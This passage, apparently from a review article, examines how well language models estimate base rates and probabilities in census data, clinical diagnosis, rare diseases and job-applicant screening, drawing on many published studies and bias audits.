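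The same thing happened when the facts in the prompt said little about income. Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's race and place of birth, then added facts two at a time. Both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were less confident with less information. But across these prompts, the pretrained version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06, compared with 0.16 to 0.41 for the instruction-tuned version.

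Prior correction cannot fix either pattern. If two equally large groups have true rates of 20% and 80%, and an overconfident model answers 2% and 98%, its average answer is 50%. That matches the base rate, so prior correction changes nothing. The model has overweighted the evidence, and the remedy is to shrink all its log odds by the same factor. For Gemma, which overstated nearly everyone's income, a shift is at least the right kind of correction.

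On all five census tasks that Cruz and colleagues used, asking for a percentage improved calibration for most instruction-tuned models, but slightly worsened their ranking on four. GPT-4o mini's ECE on the income task fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but Llama 3 70B barely changed and Yi 34B got worse. Results for pretrained-only models were mixed. At least one model was well calibrated on each task, but it was a different model each time, so good calibration on one outcome is no evidence of good calibration on another.

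A model's estimates can also be too high or too low for one group. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 17 points lower on average than Asian people with the same true probability of a high income, and the difference was 13 points for Yi 34B. These were the two worst cases, and some pretrained-only models erred in the opposite direction.

### Whether a yes-or-no answer is a frequency

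A model's answer probabilities may not reflect what it knows about population rates. "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" is a question about one person, so the sensible reply is the more likely one. If 20% of 16-year-olds have used it, someone who always answers "no" is right 80% of the time, while someone who answers "yes" for a random 20% of them is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Pretraining rewards a model for matching proportions, but post-training that rewards correct answers favours a confident "no". A model could therefore know the correct rate and still give "yes" a probability near zero. This would explain why instruction tuning makes answers more extreme, though Cruz and colleagues did not test the cause.

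Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, draw the same distinction for opinion surveys. They treat answer probabilities as a model's behaviour and stated percentages as its knowledge of a group. They asked three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and the newer OLMo-3.1-32B, to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the model's most probable answer differed from the one it gave the largest percentage. On entropy, a standard measure of spread, real opinions averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and answer probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51. Yet the two methods' top answers matched people's most common answers about equally well.

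The researchers prompted the model to respond as a typical member of the group, which favors a single typical answer. The narrow spread is therefore partly a result of the prompt, as were the near-identical patients that o3-mini and R1 invented for each disease.

The objection considerably weakens the scores of 22 and 17 in the Plečko benchmark as evidence of what models know, because a model that always gives the best single answer would score about 0 whatever it knew. It does not explain the low scores for stated percentages, where the questions ask for a frequency outright and the best scores were still only 41 and 33. Stated percentages were also far from accurate in a wider test by Liu and colleagues of six models, including GPT-4.1 and the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across three sets of opinion questions, the models would have had to move an average of 29% of the total to different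 answers to match the real group.

How much the objection matters also depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants to know a rate should ask the model for it. But some applications use answer probabilities as risk scores, or generate thousands of simulated people one at a time. In those applications, the extreme answers cause errors even if the model could have stated the right rate.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

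If stated percentages are the better guide to what a model knows, it matters whether the model also acts on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four medical tasks. One used the US government's telephone health survey, which is also one of the ten datasets in the Plečko benchmark. The model read a few facts about a person, such as age group, blood pressure and weight, and stated the probability that the person had diabetes or prediabetes. In a separate conversation, it read the same facts and chose a positive diagnosis, a negative diagnosis or no decision.

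The test assumes that if a model's stated probability contains all the information the model uses, its decisions should not help predict who is ill among people given the same probability. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities did not.

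Adding a model's decision to its stated probability usually improved predictions of who was ill only slightly. Averaged over the four tasks, it reduced squared error by 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the diabetes survey, the reduction was under 1% for the first two models and about 30% for Llama. Llama's stated probabilities were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. Telling the model that it would be scored by squared error should not change an honest estimate, but it typically moved Llama's diabetes probabilities by 25 percentage points, compared with about 4 when the original prompt was repeated.

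Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the stated probabilities against real outcomes. The gap remained, as it had to, because neither recalibration nor prior correction adds information about the patient. They did not test whether the stated probabilities match the survey's rates. In practice, correcting a stated probability helps a user who applies their own threshold to it, but may not change what the model does when it makes the decision itself.

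### Results for newer models

The newest models in the Plečko benchmark date from the first half of 2025. Researchers have used different tests for later models, so the results are not directly comparable, but in several of these tests the models again get the overall level wrong.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* had models including Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 simulate answers to the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every demographic group with national survey data. Since 10 points is the usual threshold for depression, an error of this size would make depression look much more common than it is. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) compared simulated residents of Colorado and Mississippi with real survey data. A GPT model and a Gemini model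 both reproduced Colorado's better health, slightly exaggerating it, but underestimated the share of people without health insurance.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) measure how many people one would have to sample to estimate a quantity as well as a model does. They asked models for 178 quantities that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. For health quantities, o4-mini's estimate beat a random sample of five people 74% of the time, a sample of 10 60% of the time, a sample of 20 47% of the time and a sample of 30 38% of the time. Its estimates were therefore about as good as a sample of between 10 and 20 people. For salaries, it did worse than a sample of five more than half the time. Across the models tested, which also included o3-mini and Qwen3-235B, confidence was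 only weakly related to accuracy.

Most of these quantities are averages, but the same scale applies roughly to rates. If the true rate is 20%, the rate in a sample of 15 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points. A few dozen local records may therefore give a better base rate than the model, provided they are a fair sample of the cases the model will be used on.

Models do much better when the data are in the prompt. In *Beyond Facts*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 YouTube comments about a film or song released after their training data ended, and asked what share of the comments were positive or concerned a given topic. GPT-5.1 placed an average of 7% of the total in the wrong category, Claude Sonnet 4.5 9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10%, compared with 35% for a guess that gives every category an equal share. Even without the comments, the models beat the equal guess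 using only facts such as the title, cast and plot. They were less accurate when a question combined topic and sentiment, and GPT-5.1 misplaced 15% on those questions. These models can estimate proportions from text in the prompt, which suggests that much of the error in population rates comes from what they retained in training.

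## Estimating the probability of disease

Before ordering a test, a doctor has a pretest probability that the patient has the disease, and the result updates it to a posttest probability. The pretest probability is the prior for the test, but it usually already includes some evidence about the patient. For a healthy 45-year-old woman having a routine mammogram, it is the rate of breast cancer among women like her. For a smoker with a fever and a cough, it combines the rate of pneumonia in primary care with the evidence from the fever and cough, so a mistake about either makes the estimate wrong.

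If a model gives both a pretest and a posttest probability, dividing the posttest odds by the pretest odds gives the likelihood ratio it implicitly used. Comparing that ratio with the test's measured accuracy shows whether the model misjudged the patient's starting risk or the test result.

### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) wrote five problems of this kind and collected answers from 553 US primary care clinicians. An expert panel used published studies to set reference ranges. The four clinical cases are a 35-year-old smoker with fever, a productive cough and breathlessness; the woman having a routine mammogram; a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and a normal ECG; and a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The fifth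 problem is abstract and includes all the numbers. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people.

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 each problem 100 times at temperature 1. The table shows the median answers in percent. It gives GPT-4's clinical figures to the same decimal place as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) did in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

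| Case | Before test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 25–42 | 72 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 0.2–0.3 | 1.4 | 5 | 3–9 | 7.8 | 50 |
| Cardiac ischaemia (stress test) | 1–4.4 | 2.5 | 10 | 2–11 | 68.7 | 70 |
| Asymptomatic bacteriuria (urine culture) | 0–1 | 25.6 | 20 | 0–8.3 | 90 | 80 |
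| Abstract problem | 0.1 (given) | – | – | 2 | 2 | 95 |

Before any test, GPT-4 estimated the probability of pneumonia at about twice the reference value. It gave the man with foul-smelling urine a 26% chance of a urinary tract infection, compared with a reference value of at most 1%. In the other three clinical cases, the clinicians overestimated even more than GPT-4 did.

Rodman and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results in all five cases. Part of that advantage came from GPT-4's answers varying less. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was smaller (26 points versus 32) because a quarter of the clinicians answered 50% or higher.

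In the abstract problem, of every 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and test positive, and 4,995 healthy people also test positive, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. GPT-4 gave that answer almost every time. The clinicians' median answer was 95%, which is the share of healthy people who correctly test negative. Bar-Hillel's participants similarly repeated the witness's accuracy in the cab problem. GPT-4 therefore used the base rate when the prompt stated it. But this is a standard classroom exercise that was probably in GPT-4's training data, and it tests arithmetic more than medicine. In the clinical cases, GPT-4 itself had to supply the prior and the test's accuracy.

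### Separating the prior from the evidence

The next table shows the likelihood ratio of a positive result in each clinical case. Morgan and colleagues took the reference values from the literature, and the other values are calculated from the median answers. The table also includes o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, which Brodeur and colleagues tested 100 times on each of the same cases.

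| Test | Reference | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 2.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Mammogram | 13–33 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 19 |
| Stress test | 2.0–2.7 | 86 | 2.3 | 21 |
| Urine culture | 9 | 26 | 51 | 16 |

In the chest pain case, GPT-4 gave the test result too much weight, an error that prior correction cannot fix. Its pretest estimate of 2.5%, which Rodman and colleagues round to 3%, was already within the reference range. Moving from 2.5% to its post-test estimate of 69% implies that a positive stress test is 86 times as probable in a patient with ischaemia as in one without (72 times with the rounded figures). The true ratio is below three, which would have raised 2.5% to about 6%.

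GPT-4's error in the urinary case was mostly in the prior. Its pretest odds were at least 34 times too high, while its likelihood ratio was only about three times too high. Rodman and colleagues trace this to the question, which asked about a urinary tract infection although the patient had asymptomatic bacteriuria, meaning bacteria in the urine without symptoms of infection. Some clinicians noticed the discrepancy, but GPT-4's estimate did not account for it. The model may have applied a figure that was sensible for patients with urinary symptoms to a man who had none.

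For pneumonia, GPT-4 overestimated both the prior probability and the strength of a positive X-ray as evidence. Replacing its prior of 72% with the middle of the reference range, 33.5%, would lower its answer after a positive X-ray from 95% to 79%, still well above the reference of 46–65%. GPT-4 also gave too much weight to a negative X-ray, which partly offset its high prior. It answered 25%, whereas the correct likelihood ratio of 0.33 would have given 46%, further from the reference of 10–19%.

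The mammogram case poses the biggest problem for attempts to repair a model by fixing its base rates. GPT-4 put the probability of disease after a positive result at 7.8%, which was within the reference range only because a prior about six times too high offset a likelihood ratio less than half the correct value. Correcting only the prior, to 0.25%, would have lowered the answer to 1.5%, which is too low.

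All of these ratios are calculated from the median answer before a test and the median answer after it, which may come from different runs. Morgan and colleagues also calculated each clinician's own likelihood ratio and took the median of those, which was 4.8 for the X-ray, 44 for the mammogram, 21 for the stress test and 9 for the urine culture, against 4.8, 19, 21 and 16 in the table. Using separate medians can therefore put a ratio off by a factor of about two, which is far too little to explain GPT-4's stress test figure. It could matter more for the mammogram, but GPT-4's answers there hardly varied, with the middle half of its pretest estimates running from 1.4% to 1.5%.

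The newer o1-preview improved on GPT-4's estimates in some cases but not in others. It estimated the probability of breast cancer at 0.3% before the test, and raised its estimate for cardiac ischaemia from 5% to 10.9% after a positive result, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. But it still put pneumonia at 70% before the X-ray. In the urinary case it started at 15%, lower than GPT-4, then overrated the culture so much that it reached the same 90%. The journal version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), describes o1-preview as only modestly better than GPT-4 on these problems overall.

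After positive tests, GPT-4 and the clinicians often gave nearly the same wrong probability, such as 69% and 70% for ischaemia. A model trained on clinicians' writing could learn their habit of overrating positive results, though four cases are too few to show that GPT-4 did.

### Hospital patients and a nearly constant answer

Researchers using real patients' records can count how many had the disease, instead of relying on an expert panel to judge the right probability, as written cases require. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, used the records of 660 patients at a large US hospital. Physicians reading the charts found sepsis in 43% of them, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text and asked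 two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, whether the patient had each disease.

They first read the answer probabilities, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. These fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient and every disease. The average AUC was 0.50, so the models ranked patients no better than chance. Since the output was nearly the same for sepsis as for heart failure, it more likely reflects how readily the models produce the two letters than a belief about either disease.

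A constant output also produces a misleading pattern in the calibration scores. If every prediction is 0.33, all patients fall in one bin, and the ECE is the distance between 0.33 and the base rate. That distance is 0.10 for sepsis, 0.17 for arrhythmia and 0.22 for heart failure. The reported values roughly follow this pattern, at 0.07, 0.18 and 0.21 for Mistral and 0.07, 0.21 and 0.25 for Llama. For this method, the predictions were equally uninformative for all three conditions, although Gao and colleagues describe performance as deteriorating for the less common ones. If a third of the patients had had arrhythmia, the same predictions would have had an ECE near zero for that condition.

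Stated percentages were no better at ranking patients, with an average AUC of 0.51, and they were erratic. Llama's ECE for heart failure was 0.77. Since only 11% of patients had the disease, Llama must have given nearly everyone a very high probability. When the prompt also gave the patient's sex, Llama's ECE dropped to 0.01, while Mistral's barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.58. A correction fitted to Llama's answers under the first prompt would have made its answers under the second badly miscalibrated.

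The researchers also trained a conventional classifier on the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. For sepsis, it ranked patients almost as well as a classifier trained on the raw hospital data, and its ECE across the three diseases ranged from 0.05 to 0.13. The embeddings therefore contained the relevant information, even though the models' answers didn't reflect it. This is weaker evidence of medical knowledge than it may seem, because the input text contained the laboratory values and the classifier learned from labelled patients which values matter. The labels also taught the classifier how common each disease was in that hospital, information the language models had no access to.

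Other models err in the opposite way. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found that raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia data. Recalibrating them against known outcomes reduced their squared error to about that of the best conventional models.

### GPT-5 and outcomes after a brain haemorrhage

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B are old, and newer models rank patients far better. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the admission data and brain scans of 175 patients at a Japanese hospital and asked for the probability that each would leave hospital needing help with daily life or die there. They compared its estimates with those of a conventional model trained on 352 earlier patients from the same hospital.

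Both models had an AUC of 0.85, but their probabilities were not equally accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a poor outcome, 0 otherwise). They scaled it so that giving every patient the overall rate scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The conventional model scored 0.23, GPT-4.1 scored 0.13, and GPT-5 scored −0.17. The interval around GPT-5's score runs from −0.58 to 0.10, so GPT-5 was probably worse than giving every patient the overall rate, though it may have been slightly better.

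GPT-5's probabilities were generally too low. In this group, 79% of patients had poor outcomes, and GPT-5 could not have learned this rate from a single patient's record. One possible cause, which the researchers did not test, is the timing of the outcome. The best-known clinical score for these patients predicts recovery at 90 days, by which time some have improved, so a model that had learned 90-day rates would be too optimistic about outcomes at discharge.

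This kind of error affects decisions. Suppose a hospital flags patients as high-risk when their estimated probability of disease is above 50%, and counts a false alarm as being as bad as a missed case. The net benefit is then the share of patients flagged correctly minus the share flagged wrongly. With a base rate of about 79%, flagging every patient scored about 0.59, while following GPT-5 scored 0.50. A doctor using that threshold would have done better to ignore GPT-5 and flag everyone. At a threshold of 80%, GPT-5 scored 0.16 and flagging everyone scored −0.03, so GPT-5's ranking of patients did help when the threshold was near the base rate.

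When the researchers put the conventional model's predictions and coefficients into the prompt, GPT-5's scaled score rose to 0.19 and its AUC to 0.87. The scaled score was still below the conventional model's own, and the researchers suspect that GPT-5 simply anchored on the number it was given. They ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, after finding in preliminary tests that more reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy.

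### Reading the error from an intercept and a slope

As in the census tasks, good ranking with poor probabilities can come from a wrong prior or from overweighted evidence. With outcomes for enough patients, one can tell these apart by fitting a line:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the prediction

Perfect predictions give an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A prior whose odds are three times too high leaves the slope at 1 but makes the intercept −ln 3, or about −1.1. Overweighting the evidence lowers the slope and, when the base rate is far from 50%, can also shift the intercept. A nonzero intercept is therefore clear evidence of a wrong prior only if the slope is close to 1.

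*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* found almost exactly that pattern when a GPT model and a Gemini model predicted which of about 2,200 students would screen positive on a questionnaire. Gemini's slope was 1.04 and its intercept was −1.21, so students it gave a 50% chance of screening positive actually had about a 23% chance. The GPT model's slope was 0.89 and its intercept was −0.95. Both models weighted the evidence about right but started from odds about three times too high, an error that prior correction can fix.

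The study also tested the two language models and two conventional models on a second group of similar size. All four intercepts rose, by between 0.19 and 0.28, and the slopes changed little. Label shift should produce this pattern, so positive screens were probably somewhat more common in the second group. The conventional models were also susceptible to a wrong prior. In the first group, logistic regression had an intercept of −1.39, which was worse than that of either language model.

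A language model's predicted probabilities can be close to the right overall level. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted a complication that, judging by the reported accuracy figures, affected about 30% of patients. At three stages of care, its calibration intercepts were −0.04, −0.24 and −0.35, and its calibration slopes rose from 0.81 to 0.97. The largest intercept error made the predicted odds only 1.4 times too high.

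Even without outcome data, researchers can test how a model weighs evidence by changing one fact about an invented patient and seeing how far the estimate moves. A wrong prior cancels out if the change is measured in log odds. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* used a similar test on 129 invented pregnancies, comparing the weights eight models gave to known risk factors with those of a validated risk calculator. The models' fidelity scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, so correcting their base rates would still leave errors that differ between models.

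Training on outcomes can greatly improve calibration. In *TRIAGE* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, used zero-shot, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239 on hospital records. The researchers' own model had an ECE of 0.180 after learning from examples and 0.038 after a further stage of reinforcement learning. GPT-5.1, also used zero-shot, ranked patients less well than specialized models, by a small margin on one set of records and a very large one on another.

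The most recent models do well on written cases. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), every answer to which GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of 0.90 or more was correct. Those answers covered nearly all of the examination questions and 44% of the diagnostic cases. This is a real improvement on the stated confidence of earlier models, but the test was whether an answer matched the key. A model that is well calibrated on a set of cases may not be well calibrated in a clinic, because the people who compile the set decide how often each disease appears in it.

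### Accuracy on rare diseases

The choice of cases matters most for rare diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) drew 2,000 patients from a collection of published records and gave 16 configurations of language models a list of each patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature. The table shows how often the first diagnosis from some of these configurations was correct. "Ultra-rare" means that fewer than 10 people in a million have the disease, and "less rare" covers everything more common. The last row shows results for a program that matches findings against a database of disease profiles.

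| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Even a perfect diagnostician would be less accurate on rare diseases, so the models' drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that they have the wrong base rates. If two diseases cause identical findings and one is ten times as common, the best guess is always the common one, which is wrong for every patient with the rare one. The same applies to the models' overconfidence on ultra-rare cases, which Jiang and colleagues call dangerous. A diagnostician whose probabilities are exactly right for the whole population will still look overconfident when checked only on patients who turned out to have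 a rare disease.

The benchmark also has its own base rates. Nearly half of the sampled patients had an ultra-rare disease, a far larger share than any ordinary clinic would see. A program that ignores prevalence, such as the profile matcher, therefore suits this sample better than it would suit a clinic. The same objection applies to *MoBayes* (2026). In its test on 49 diseases, a language model working alone lost much of its accuracy on the rarest third, while the accuracy of a system with an explicit Bayesian calculation barely changed. But that system's tables linking symptoms to diseases ignore prevalence, so its accuracy would be expected to stay steady.

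The comparison between language models is more informative. A model that only shifted its prior towards rare diseases would become more accurate on them and less accurate on the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the small models on both groups. Much of the small models' trouble with ultra-rare diseases must therefore have been that they did not know which findings go with which disease, which no choice of base rates would fix.

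The size of the drop also depends on how the results are averaged. One well-known condition, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for 35% of the less rare cases in the full collection. When each disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy is 2 to 6 times as high on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones, instead of 9 to 25 times. With this equal weighting, the profile matcher is more accurate on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones. Its accuracy may be overstated because some patient records and disease profiles share sources. Under the strictest control for this overlap, its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases falls to 5.2%.

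Less common diseases are also written about less, so these results cannot easily separate the effect of prevalence from that of exposure in training. *MoBayes* attributes the results to exposure, arguing that diseases mentioned more often in medical text get too much probability. Jiang and colleagues tried to hold exposure constant by comparing diseases with the same number of published cases in their collection, and 95% of the gap between the two groups remained. However, a second version of the test had only 13 closely matched pairs, and the number of cases in one collection is a rough substitute for what a model has read. Jiang and colleagues also cite another study of rare diseases that found no decline with prevalence but a clear one with the number of mentions in the medical literature.

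## Screening job applicants

Two base rates matter in hiring. The first is the share of applicants who are suitable for a job, or whom an employer calls back for an interview. This share should determine how selective a screener is. The second is the demographic make-up of an occupation, such as the share of engineers who are women. Models encode some of these statistics, but using them to judge an individual applicant is what economists call statistical discrimination.

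### How many applicants models recommend

There is little evidence on the first base rate. Many audits ask a model to choose between two candidates, which fixes the share selected at half. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides the most useful figures. It tested 14 models on 6,007 entry-level US job postings, using the design of a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent invented applications to large companies. Each posting had four pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The model acted as a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.

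Thirteen of the models answered yes for between 25% and 91% of applicants. For the other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the paper gives a rate of 13% in its results on race and 45% in its results on gender. No other model's two rates differ by more than nine percentage points, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

Human employers can be far more selective. In a 2004 field experiment using job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, they called back about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names and 9.7% of those with distinctively White names. These figures are only a rough benchmark, because callback rates vary with the job and the period. The overall callback rate in the newer experiment that Gao, Jiang and Yan copied would be a fairer comparison, but they don't give it.

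The spread between models is stronger evidence of a problem, because they all judged the same kinds of applicants for the same jobs. With 200 applicants, one model would recommend 50 and another 182. The prompt did not say how many people had applied or how many the company could interview, so the models could not work out how many to recommend. A model may also have recommended everyone it judged suitable, although an employer with ten interview slots turns away many suitable people. These results do not show what share of applicants was suitable.

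Estimated probabilities of being hired can be too high for the same reason. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash assess invented freelancers for software projects. The model gave them an average hiring probability of about 65%. All the profiles were at least minimally relevant, but if 20 such freelancers competed for one project, these probabilities would add up to about 13 hires. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), none of the nine models acting as hiring managers rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two gave every candidate the same rating.

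Some models also give higher numerical scores than others. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to score the same 60 résumés from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 3.8, and the other four averaged between 6.5 and 7.0. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the cut-off on a 100-point scale ranged from 53 to 73 across models. That paper recommends a small pilot study for each type of job before relying on a cut-off.

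A wrong overall level matters less if the model ranks applicants well, because an employer can interview the top ten. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o separated matching from non-matching résumés with an AUC of about 0.90. Finer distinctions are harder, and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", an employer who receives 182 recommendations cannot tell from them whom to interview first.

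### Accurate averages and unequal treatment

The make-up of an occupation is usually the wrong statistic for judging an applicant, even if accuracy is the only goal. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for an engineering job, and a quarter of each group is suitable. Of the 25 suitable applicants, 20 are men, yet a woman who applies is as likely to be suitable as a man. As with disease rates, the share of suitable applicants who are men (80%) is different from the share of male applicants who are suitable (25%).

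The problem is harder when the groups really do differ. Suppose 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants are suitable, and a certain résumé is six times as common among suitable applicants as among unsuitable ones. By Bayes' rule, a man with that résumé has a 72% chance of being suitable and a woman has a 60% chance. Both estimates are calibrated, but an employer who sets the cutoff for interviews at 65% will interview every man with this résumé and no woman with it, even though 60% of those women are suitable.

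Using accurate group rates improves the average prediction by treating applicants with the same qualifications differently. The size of the improvement depends on what the résumé leaves out. If the résumé contained everything relevant to suitability, knowing the applicant's sex would not improve the prediction. The rates may also be inaccurate, or reflect earlier discrimination in who received training and experience.

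Such treatment can be unlawful even when the rates are accurate. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of their race or sex, with a narrow exception for jobs that require a particular sex. The law protects individuals, so a true group average does not justify rejecting a member of that group. Courts are now considering how discrimination law applies to screening software. In June 2026, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

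This limits the use of prior correction. Correcting a diagnostic model separately for each demographic group can make it more accurate for everyone. In hiring, the same correction would give two identical résumés different scores because of the applicants' sex.

### What the audits found

Most of the models that Gao, Jiang and Yan tested gave women and applicants with Black names slightly more callbacks. The table shows some of their results. A positive gap means more callbacks for White names or men, and a negative gap means the opposite.

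| Model | Callback rate, race audit | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.4 (not significant) | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.6 | −0.7 |

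The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the audit. They also say that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the gap found among human employers, which was 1.6 points in the field experiment they copied. That comparison depends on the selection rate. In the 2004 experiment, White names received about 50% more callbacks than Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo recommended nearly everyone, so White names received only about 2% more. The odds of a callback, which are less affected by the overall rate, were about 1.5 times as high for White names with the employers and 1.3 times as high with the model. Claude 3 Haiku was much more selective, so with its gap of 5.8 points, women received about a quarter more callbacks than men.

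Even when a model's average gap is near zero, an individual applicant could still lose an interview because of a name. GPT-5.4-mini reached different decisions on the man and the woman in about 7% of pairs, but the differences favoured each sex about equally often.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found a similar tilt across 177 US occupations. They asked 29 models to choose between two candidates with different qualifications, and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. After accounting for qualifications, instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. If two candidates are otherwise identical, a 13% advantage means the model chooses the woman about 53% of the time. *Quantifying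 Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that women were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the tilt extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. They converted US résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average on the ten-point scale. The difference was significant for all five models except Llama 3.3 70B, and it was similar in finance and healthcare.

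Some audits found almost no gender effect. Hoffmann and colleagues studied an occupation in which about 90% of freelancers are men and found that gender had very little influence on Gemini's scores on average. Iso and colleagues found no gender effect for GPT-4o, even in occupations dominated by one sex, although GPT-4o had the strongest tilt towards women in the Japanese study. Iso and colleagues' statistical method sets small effects to exactly zero, which may explain part of this disagreement.

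The largest differences appeared when models had almost no information about the candidates. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six small open-weight models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, the model chose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", described as equally qualified. The researchers then reversed the order of the two names.

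| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1% | 100% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 99% | 93% |

Only three of the six models favoured men in the original order, and two in the reversed order, although the abstract says that most do. Ministral's apparent bias against women was almost entirely a preference for one position in the order. Llama 3.1 was the most stable, so the researchers used it for their detailed analysis. It chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of jobs in personal care. Across broad occupational groups, its choices correlated strongly (0.84) with how often employers in the group explicitly asked for women. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded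 advertisements that stated a preference.

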